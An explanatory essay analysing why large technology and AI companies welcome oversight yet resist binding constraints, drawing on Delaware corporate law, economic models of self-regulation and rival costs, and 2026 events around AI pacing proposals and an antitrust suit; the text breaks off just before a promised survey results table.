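# Why large technology companies and their leaders publicly accept oversight while resisting binding constraints

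## What counts as oversight and what counts as a binding constraint

Large technology companies are subject to public law, contracts, their own charters, and published promises that they can withdraw. Their leaders, particularly those of AI developers, often say that they welcome regulation, outside auditors and independent boards. Many of the same companies have opposed specific laws that would have let a government stop or fine them, and some have adopted charters that keep a founder in charge whatever the other shareholders want. These positions need not be contradictory, because a company can sincerely invite inspectors while fighting anyone who could overrule it. The first question is who can make the company do something that its leaders do not want to do. Much of the rest depends on the answer, which is easier to establish than whether the leaders are sincere.

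Oversight means that someone outside a company's management examines or advises on its conduct, with or without power to change it. A binding constraint is a rule or right that someone else can enforce against the wishes of the company's leaders, and that those leaders cannot cancel alone. The categories overlap, since a health inspector who can shut a restaurant both oversees and constrains it, while a consultant the owner hires to inspect the kitchen only oversees it. "Leaders" here means the founders and top executives who run the company, whether their power comes from their jobs or from their shares. Directors who hold no executive job sit outside management, so a board can oversee. Whether it can also constrain the leaders depends on who can replace the directors.

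### A five-part test

Five questions are enough to sort most arrangements.

1. Who chooses the overseer?
2. What can the overseer see?
3. What can the overseer stop?
4. What penalty follows a breach?
5. Who can change the rule?

A company is under oversight when someone outside management can examine its conduct. A constraint is binding when someone outside management can stop the conduct or penalize a breach, and the company's leaders cannot rewrite the rule by themselves. The choice of overseer affects whether anyone ever uses a power that exists on paper, but it is not part of either definition.

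Good evidence on this point comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). All 473 plants in the sample had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and under the normal system each plant picked and paid its own auditor. The regulator could close a plant over a bad report. Yet when independent technicians measured the same emissions again, they found that 29% of audits under the normal system had reported a false pass. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator thought the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

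For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a flat fee from a central pool, sent technicians to re-check a sample of readings and, in the second year, tied the auditor's pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked in both halves at the same time reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the gain did not come from hiring better people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. But it does show that a strict law failed because the companies it regulated controlled the information needed to enforce it.

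### One promise in five versions

A hypothetical company promises to test each new AI model before release to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Three days before a launch, the tests come back with a bad result, but the chief executive wants to go ahead. What happens next depends on the form of the promise.

| Form of the promise | Who chooses the overseer | What the overseer can see | What it can stop | Penalty for a breach | Who can change the rule |
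|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Nobody; the company tests itself | What the company publishes | Nothing | Bad press | The company, at any time |
| Paid auditor | The company | What the audit terms allow | Nothing | A critical report, if the terms let the auditor publish | The company, once the audit contract ends |
| Board committee with a veto | The board | Internal records | The release | Dismissal of an executive who ignores the veto | The board, and whoever can replace the board |
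| Contract with a customer | The company and the customer | What the contract grants | Usually nothing directly | Damages, loss of the customer | Both parties together |
| Statute | The government | What the law compels the company to hand over | The release | Fines | The legislature |

The blog post is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no outsider can enforce and that the company can change. The chief executive can ignore it and launch on Friday, or edit it on Thursday to allow the launch.

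A company that hires an auditor lets an outsider see more of its work but keeps the power to stop a launch. How much the auditor sees is also negotiated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing of the leading AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers took part voluntarily, and when they shared private information, they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who hopes for early access to the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from reviews that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

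Oversight of this kind can still change a company's conduct without any power to compel it, at least where the company, unlike the invented chief executive, is willing to act on the findings. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in tests before release, and the developers then fixed them.

A board committee with a veto can stop a company from releasing a model. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, to the extent that a resolution or the company's bylaws (its internal rules) provide. If the board delegated the powers by resolution, it can normally take them back with another. The veto therefore binds a chief executive who lacks the support of a board majority, but it hardly binds a founder with enough votes to replace the directors. For that founder, the veto is little more binding than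 a promise in a blog post.

Suppose the company instead signs a contract with a large customer, promising not to release any model until a tester both sides accept has passed it. The leaders can no longer change the rule alone, and a breach costs them money. But the contract is weaker than the committee in one respect, because the customer will usually have to sue for damages after the launch unless a judge agrees to order a halt. The customer can also waive the promise, and probably will if it wants the new model early. The people a biological weapon would harm are not parties to the contract.

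A statute changes all five answers. An agency that the company did not pick can demand the test records, block the launch and impose a fine, and only the legislature can alter the terms. The company can still lobby that legislature, before and after the vote, or ask the US Congress for a federal override, a law that cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. The size of the fine also matters. If the agency catches one breach in ten and the fine is $10 million, the expected cost of an early launch is $1 million, and a company that stands to gain $5 million may launch anyway. The agency can prevent this by blocking the launch, provided that it learns of the bad result before the launch on Friday.

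### Who controls the board

The strength of the committee's veto depends on company law. Many large US companies are registered in Delaware, so its law serves as the standard case.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and some founders have used that exception to give themselves shares with extra votes. The directors run the company or supervise the people who do, and they hire and fire the chief executive. Even a majority owner cannot bypass the board to appoint officers. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes how a Delaware court rejected one such attempt. A majority owner can ordinarily remove the directors without giving a reason, though if they serve staggered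 terms, the default rule allows removal only for cause. The owner can then elect directors who will appoint the person the owner wants. In young companies, venture capital investors usually obtain board seats along with their shares (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and those seats give them influence over who runs the firm.

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is harder to change than a board resolution. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must propose most amendments and a majority of the voting stock must approve them. Open Casebook stresses that neither the directors nor the shareholders can normally force a change on the other. A charter can also require a larger majority for some decision, and then only that larger majority can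 remove the requirement. It can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, whom other shareholders cannot remove without cause. A company can use these tools to set up a mission guardian (a person or body, not chosen by investors, with power to put the company's stated mission ahead of profit), but a founder can also use them to become irremovable.

### What directors owe, and to whom

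Directors have two main legal duties, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can exempt them from paying damages.

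Directors do not owe these duties to the public. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued its directors, arguing that because most investors hold shares in many companies, directors should not raise one firm's value at the expense of the whole economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, rejected that theory in April 2024. According to the law firm Morris James's (2024) summary of the ruling, directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one corporation. A board may well decide that a dangerous release would hurt the company in the long run, but a member of the public who fears the model cannot hold the board to that.

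The duty of loyalty also forbids directors to have the company break the law for profit, and it requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company complies. In the invented example, directors therefore have a legal duty to make that effort for a testing statute, but not for a blog post about testing.

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A director satisfies this duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must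 together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares, whereas after a listing $2 million would be enough. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and it doesn't need an outside check of the report unless its own charter or bylaws require one. The subchapter sets no special vote for giving up the form, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies.

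MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that finances international students, had run short of cash, and its board approved a deal that gave control to two of its largest lenders. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not, and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, it dismissed every claim under the statute's protection for directors. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough facts to overcome that protection, even though they alleged that the committee behind the deal had breached its duties. The public benefit form therefore protects directors who want to put the mission above money, but it offers very little to anyone trying to force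 unwilling directors to do so.

A prospectus also helps show who controls a company. It is the legal document in which a company selling shares to the public must disclose its finances, risks and control structure. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, review it for missing or unclear disclosure, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. A founder can keep a majority of the votes as long as the prospectus discloses the arrangement. Under the five-part test, a prospectus lets outsiders see more but gives them no veto over what the company does. It is still better evidence than a speech, because the company is legally responsible for its accuracy.

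### Outside and inside constraint

Law can constrain a leader from outside the company, and a board can do so from inside. A leader can accept one constraint and escape the other, so asking only whether a company "accepts oversight" misses the difference. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can sincerely support a strict testing statute while no director or investor has the power to remove that founder, who then decides everything the statute doesn't cover. A chief executive whom an independent board could dismiss may still campaign against every AI bill in the country. A board can act on matters that no legislature foresaw, but it answers to shareholders, who may want a product launch as much as the chief executive does.

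### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on why companies behave as they do. Economic models can show when a profit-seeking company would gain from inviting rules or promising restraint, but not that any company acted for that reason. Survey experiments can test whether reading about a company's promises reduces support for a law. If it does, such promises are useful to the company, though it may have made them for other reasons. Letters, testimony and lobbying filings on bills are the most direct evidence of conduct, but a company may oppose a bill because it is a bad bill, and some lobbying leaves no public record. Studies of industry influence compare what companies asked for with what lawmakers adopted, but a match can be hard to interpret because lawmakers may have already agreed with the companies. Audits of voluntary promises compare them with the company's visible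 behaviour, so a poor score can mean that the company broke a promise or only that it didn't document keeping it.

Charters and prospectuses show who holds formal power, but only confrontations show whether that power works in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and that within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Such confrontations are rare and each has unusual circumstances, so they are only weak evidence for general conclusions.

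Outsiders can seldom tell why a company takes a position, because they rarely see the meeting where the company decides it, and the public explanation comes from people with a reason to sound responsible. A single decision also usually fits more than one motive. A company that opposes a state testing law may want to protect its profits, think the tests are useless, or prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. A long series of decisions narrows the possibilities somewhat. If a company objects only to clumsy drafting, it should at some point support a well-drafted law that could still stop it from doing what it wants, and the public record can show whether it ever has.

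## Economic explanations for welcoming oversight and resisting constraint

Economists and sociologists have given five explanations for why a large technology company might welcome oversight and resist binding constraints. The company may make promises to prevent a law, seek laws that hurt its rivals, accept restraint only if its rivals do too, distrust fixed rules in a fast-changing field, or adopt policies that barely affect its daily work. More than one explanation can apply at once, and a company's lobbyists, engineers and founders may have different motives.

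### Promises that head off a law

A company engages in forestalling self-regulation when it voluntarily restrains itself to make a law less likely or less strict. The standard economic model comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), which deals with pollution. In this model, citizens who want a law must learn about the problem, organize and lobby, and each would rather leave that work to someone else. Firms can take advantage of this by giving citizens part of what they want without the work.

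The game has three stages. In the first, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. In the second, citizens, who buy the product but dislike the pollution, see these cuts and decide whether to pay for a campaign. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each. In the third, the firms produce and sell with the pollution controls they now have. Economists solve such games backwards. The firms work out how citizens would respond to each possible cut, then pick the cheapest one that prevents a campaign, as long as it costs them less than facing the campaign would.

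Suppose a law would be worth 50 to citizens, cost them 30 to campaign for, and cost the firm 100. With no voluntary measure in place, citizens campaign and come out 20 ahead. If the firm first adopts a voluntary measure that is worth 25 to citizens and costs the firm 30, the law would add only another 25. That is less than the 30 the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Citizens end up with 25 instead of 20, and the firm saves 70.

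A firm that knew these figures would offer less, because anything worth slightly more than 20 stops the campaign. The size of the offer depends on how hard it is to organize. If a campaign cost only 10, the firm would have to offer more than 40 and might prefer to fight. If it cost more than 50, citizens would never campaign and the firm would not need to offer anything. Voluntary restraint should therefore be most common where a law is a real threat but campaigning for it is costly. In the full model, citizens and firms both do better than if they had fought over a law from scratch, provided that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. The result may still be bad for society. Citizens outnumber firms and so are more tempted to leave the lobbying to others, so even the legal standard would have been too weak, and a voluntary cut can be weaker still.

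In the working-paper version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) report that emissions of 17 toxic chemicals that US law did not then regulate fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They compared states over those years, using membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a sign of how easily citizens could press for a law. Because pollution might influence who joins such groups or moves to a state, they used membership figures predicted from other factors, such as education and voting. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a drop in emissions per dollar of goods shipped equal to about 5% of the average. Montana was the only state where the emission rate did not fall. The paper cautiously suggests that organizing was still too difficult in Montana, where a copper company had once dominated politics.

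These figures support half of the theory, that firms restrain themselves more where the threat of a law is greater. They do not show that the restraint prevented any law, though survey experiments can come closer to testing this. Membership may also be a proxy for some other characteristic of a state, and nobody collected the emissions data before 1987.

The theory also assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, which few AI companies' promises are. A cut can be binding because, for instance, the firm has built it into its machinery or has sold an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest. Maxwell and colleagues note that a non-binding measure has no strategic effect. In the example, suppose that the firm can drop its measure once the legislative session ends, and that citizens cannot campaign again. Citizens who trust the firm may end up with nothing, while the firm escapes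 nearly the whole cost of 100. Citizens who foresee this will compare a sure 20 from campaigning with 25 multiplied by the chance that the promise lasts. They should accept the promise only if that chance is at least 80%.

If citizens can campaign again just as easily, the firm has a reason to keep its word, because dropping the measure would revive the push for a law. A voluntary commitment can therefore work without being binding, but only while the threat of a law lasts. An AI company that makes promises to avert a law should strengthen them when one looks likely, weaken them once the danger has passed, and oppose the law throughout, even if it is well drafted and covers every rival. Weakening is better evidence of this motive than strengthening, because an alarming incident both makes a law more likely and gives a sincere company reason to tighten its safeguards.

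Sometimes the voluntary measure comes after the law has failed. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, gave an example in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). The Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy in early 1993, met fierce resistance and gave up by June. Later that year it proposed subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that the prospect of such a programme encourages an industry to spend more on defeating the original proposal, since defeating it will bring help instead of rules.

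### Laws that cost rivals more

Forestalling explains why a company would promise restraint, but not why it would ask for a strict law. The oldest answer is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself rather than the public. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry", a line that Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies to the largest technology companies. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might want a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs rivals more, they will produce less or charge more, and the company can raise its own price or take their customers.

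The simplest case is a law that imposes a fixed cost, such as required tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the tests, while a company with $50 million would spend 40% and might close. If the smaller company closes and its customers bring the large company more than $20 million a year in extra profit, the large company earns more than it would without the law.

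Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable AI models already favours a few large producers, because these models are very expensive to train and cheap to run. They warned that the leaders might lobby to keep others out. But a testing law could do little to exclude competitors at the very top of the market, where $20 million would add little to what an entrant must already spend on training. Smaller developers are more exposed, and so are companies that let anyone download their models. The policy analyst Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers of downloadable models often cannot monitor how people use them. A monitoring requirement would therefore burden even a rich company that released its models this way.

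A company can also use voluntary action for this purpose. Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Its patents had expired long before and margins were low, but it had a substantial lead in the substitutes. Its decision showed governments that a ban was affordable, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained more from that than any other company, though Lyon thinks the benefit to the ozone layer probably outweighed any loss of competition. Lyon contrasts DuPont with Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry created after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The trade association required every member to join, and one of the main aims was to avoid new regulation. An industry acting together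 is more likely to be trying to prevent a law than a company acting alone, which may want one.

Ball doubts that this explanation fits technology companies. Ball writes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors, and that large firms have preferred to find their way around existing rules. This is a serious objection, because a motive that companies seldom acted on for decades cannot explain much. But Ball's claim is an observation about the industry's past, not a count of lobbying positions, and since Ball published it one leading developer has asked for binding rules on its own industry. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for mandatory government testing of advanced models. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026),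 expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and some did. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compared this kind of capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic could get through it.

Amodei replied to this criticism in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. He cited a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Under such an exemption, the $50 million company in the earlier example pays nothing and the $10 billion company still pays $20 million, so the rule no longer works as a barrier against small firms. It may still hurt a rival just above the threshold. Thresholds also become outdated, as Ball warns, and one that covers only the leaders today may cover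 much smaller firms in a few years.

If a company supports regulation to burden its rivals, it will probably favor strict laws with real enforcement, prefer requirements that it can meet more cheaply than others, and oppose exemptions. This explanation fails for a company that repeatedly backs rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors.

### Restraint that rivals must share

A leader can sincerely want every company to slow down and still refuse to slow down first. In a simple game, two AI developers, company A and company B, each choose either to restrain themselves, by spending months testing every model, or to race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

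| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or show restraint. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a law fines any company 2 for racing, a company that races gets 2 when its rival shows restraint and nothing when its rival races. Each company then does better to show restraint, and both get 3. A's leader therefore has good reason to campaign for a law that could fine A, but equally good reason to reject a rule that covers only A, because B would still race and leave A with 1.

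The payoffs can include a leader's fear of disaster as well as money. But the dilemma exists only for a leader who expects others to build the dangerous system anyway. If A's leader thought that A could greatly reduce the danger by slowing down alone, the payoff for doing so would be higher and the dilemma would disappear.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI in three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone by giving a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, with limits on the pace of progress, and the third was an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. So the step Anthropic would take alone was a form of oversight, while the limits on speed depended on others.

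Oversight is useful in this game even without any power to compel, which makes that division less suspicious than it looks. When two companies face the same choice month after month, each can restrain itself for as long as the other does, provided it can tell what the other is doing. Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

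In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for a law covering all the leading developers and listed voluntary steps Anthropic was taking in the meantime. One principle is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, gives the proposed legal period as 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's own as 14. Anthropic was thus willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept for everyone, which is about what one would expect from the payoff table. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, described the offer as almost indescribably small. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay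 is harder to dismiss, and it is more than a company strictly following the table would do, since no rival had agreed to wait.

### Why rivals do not sign a contract

If both companies prefer mutual restraint, they could in principle sign a contract and sue each other over breaches. But neither can easily monitor the other's training runs, a court may not rule until after the dangerous model is released, and the contract would not bind a newcomer or a Chinese competitor. The largest obstacle is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly could well count as one.

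Some kinds of cooperation carry more antitrust risk than others. Maxwell and colleagues observe that US law bans collusion to restrict sales or raise prices but, as far as they know, does not stop firms from agreeing on voluntary pollution cuts. AI companies already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these companies have more room for joint safety work than the public discussion suggests. A shared testing standard resembles an agreement to cut pollution, but it would not end the race. A shared limit on the pace of improvement would end it, but looks more like an agreement to sell customers a worse product.

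According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote in a September essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver and that government mediation would be useful. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

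On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI company led by Elon Musk. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the alleged agreement may have harmed paying subscribers. Stan reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Whether or not they win, the case gives other executives a reason not to ask for permission in public.

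The lawsuit also shows the main weakness of this explanation. The payoff table leaves out customers and everyone else, so it would look the same for two companies fixing prices, with "keep prices high" in place of "restrain". A sincere safety pact and a cartel can both benefit the companies that join. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for what Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as a broad exemption, much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. According to the headline, the administration considers the request moat-digging. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls it a ruse.

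An antitrust waiver would also serve a company that wants to forestall a law. In the pollution model, firms that coordinate their voluntary cuts can head off laws that firms acting separately could not, because no firm can leave the cost to the others. Maxwell and colleagues see this as a reason for antitrust authorities to permit such coordination, since citizens gain from it in their model. That conclusion depends on the cuts being binding, and an informal understanding about the pace of AI would not be.

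Requests for a waiver are therefore poor evidence of motive. Support for an enforceable law is better evidence, since such a law would end the race without a private agreement. A company that wants shared restraint should back such a law once it covers the main rivals, and limit what it does alone. It should also say in advance which rivals the law must cover. Otherwise it can object to a state law because other states have none, and to a federal law because China has none.

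### Fixed rules in a changing field

Companies most often argue that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and this argument has considerable merit. Many proposals regulate a model once it passes some technical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train it. Ball describes how developers then learned to improve finished models by training them further to reason at length. The resulting models were clearly among the most capable in the world, but many of the thresholds would not have covered them. Developers also change their models nearly every week, so it is not always clear what "the model" in a statute refers to. The legal site Lawfare has similarly criticized state and federal bills because their definitions of AI may not fit later systems.

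Outdated rules can stay in force for years. Dickinson argues that early regulation may lock in early designs and protect established companies, and that agencies hesitate to update their rules because the procedure has become slow and legally risky. The investor David Sacks, as quoted by Fortune (2026), called a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China faced no such constraint. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as too slow, comparing them to a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello, but concludes that policy has to move faster.

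The argument supports adjustable rules, but companies often use it to support rules that nobody can enforce. A statute can set a goal and let an agency revise the technical details, or it can expire unless the legislature renews it. Ball, who opposes a single government regulator, proposes competing private regulators that the government would license and supervise, with protection from some lawsuits for developers that join. Lawmakers could also regulate the company as a whole instead of each model. A voluntary policy is flexible too, but the company alone decides when new evidence justifies a change, so it can drop a test because it has become useless or because it has become inconvenient.

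Rigidity can also benefit the companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each can spend money to make the final product safer, and they share the revenue. Suppose revenue is 4 times the product's final safety level, split equally, and each company pays the square of whatever safety it adds. If the developer brings safety to *b* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the developer earns 2*s* − *b*² and the specialist earns 2*s* − (*s* − *b*)².

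Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 3.

Suppose a law requires the specialist alone to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, slightly below what the market was already providing. The developer can stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist pays 3.24 to raise safety from 0 to 1.8 and keeps a profit of only 0.36, while the developer's profit rises to 3.6. The law therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.8. The paper gives an example with three specialists in which a rule on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields.

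A law that binds both companies can do much better. If it requires the developer to reach a safety level of 2 and the specialist to raise it to 4, each company adds 2 units at a cost of 4, receives 8 in revenue and earns 4. Both earn more than they did without the law, and the product is twice as safe. Each had been spending too little because half of the benefit went to the other, and neither could rely on the other to spend more. The law makes each company's spending certain. Economists call this a commitment device. A promise that either company could revise when circumstances changed would not provide that certainty.

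The model shows that a company may gain by giving up its freedom to change course, and that a company may be right when it calls a weak or badly aimed rule harmful. It does not refute the companies' argument. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product and that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. They also leave out uncertainty about what the right standard is, which is what the companies complain about.

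If a company's real concern is flexibility, it should ask for specific changes to a bill, such as a review date or letting an agency update the tests, and support the bill once those changes are made. Its own safety framework (its published policy on tests and safeguards for its most capable models) should sometimes become stricter and sometimes looser as evidence comes in. If a company asks for flexibility only when a safeguard is about to delay a product, it probably has another motive.

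### Policies on paper and work in practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that a company's policies often do not affect what it does, contrary to what the four explanations so far assume. Organizations depend on the approval of outsiders, who find it hard to judge the work itself and so look for the structures that a respectable organization is supposed to have. Organizations adopt these structures, but some would interfere with the work if applied strictly. Organizations therefore keep the structures separate from the work, mainly by avoiding close inspection and trusting staff to act in good faith.

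An AI company might create a safety committee because investors, recruits and journalists expect one. The committee meets every month and publishes careful documents, but the product team sets the launch date, and the test results reach the committee a week after the company has booked the advertising. This can happen even if the members believe in their work and the chief executive sincerely thinks the company has a strong safety process.

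The polluting plants in Gujarat submitted the audits that the law required and kept polluting, which shows how far practice can depart from paper. But they had an ordinary financial reason to do so, and this points to a difficulty with the theory. A gap between policy and practice can come from greed, confusion or rapid growth as easily as from a search for approval, so finding a gap does not show what caused it. Formal structures can also acquire real force. The people a company hires to run a safety programme may object loudly when it ignores them, and reporters and employees can point to a published policy when the company breaks it.

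Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators offers the access to daily practice that, on Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations try to avoid. If the evaluators do get to examine how Anthropic trains its models and can report what they find, that would count against this explanation in Anthropic's case. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, responds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without penalties, the evaluators could document a gap between policy and practice but could not make the company close it.

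A company whose policies are mostly for show would probably announce new committees and frameworks without changing its budgets and launch dates much. It would probably also adopt whatever its peers adopt, even when no law is likely, while a company that only wanted to prevent laws would have no reason to do so. And it would probably worry less about a law that requires documents than about one that requires inspections.

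### Predictions that separate the explanations

A well-designed bill could help distinguish these motives. It might bind every leading developer, exempt small companies, let an agency update the technical standards, and give government inspectors access to the developers' work. Companies with different motives should react to such a bill differently, and the last column of the table lists the expected reactions.

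| Explanation | What the company should do over time | What would count against it | Reaction to the imagined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | Tighten its promises as a law approaches and loosen them when the threat fades | Promises stay strict long after the threat has gone | Opposes it and offers a promise instead |
| Burdening rivals | Back strict rules that it can meet more cheaply than others | It backs rules that cost it more than its rivals | Tries to remove the exemption |
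| Shared restraint | Back binding rules for all its main rivals and do only a little alone | It opposes an enforceable rule that covers those rivals | Supports it |
| Flexibility | Ask for adjustable rules and revise its own policies in both directions | It opposes adjustable rules too, or only ever loosens its policies | Supports it after arguing over details |
| Policy apart from practice | Announce policies that leave budgets and launch dates unchanged | Its safety staff delay an important launch, or outsiders confirm that practice matches policy | Praises it but resists the inspectors |

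## Experiments on whether company promises reduce demand for laws

The forestalling explanation is that a company restrains itself to avoid a stricter law. This works only if the company's promise makes voters, activists or officials want the law less. Researchers can test whether it does without knowing the company's motives. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the texts.

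### When a whole industry promises

In the largest test, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Each person read the arguments for and against a strict law, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, and rated their support for it. They then read about a voluntary measure by the industry and rated the same law again. The measure was either strong or weak, and either all the companies or only half of them adopted it. For tuna, the strong measure was to stop fishing in 40% of the waters where the fish live, and the weak one was to stop in 20%. For a proposed ban on plastic food and drink containers, the voluntary measure was a promise to use 70% or 30% recycled plastic. The other issues were genetically modified food, insecticides that may kill bees, wind turbines that kill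 birds, and the fuel efficiency of cars.

According to the *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), the activists were 2,374 members and supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 adults from the general public and 923 federal, state and local officials. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much support for the law fell, on average, after people read about their first voluntary measure on each issue.

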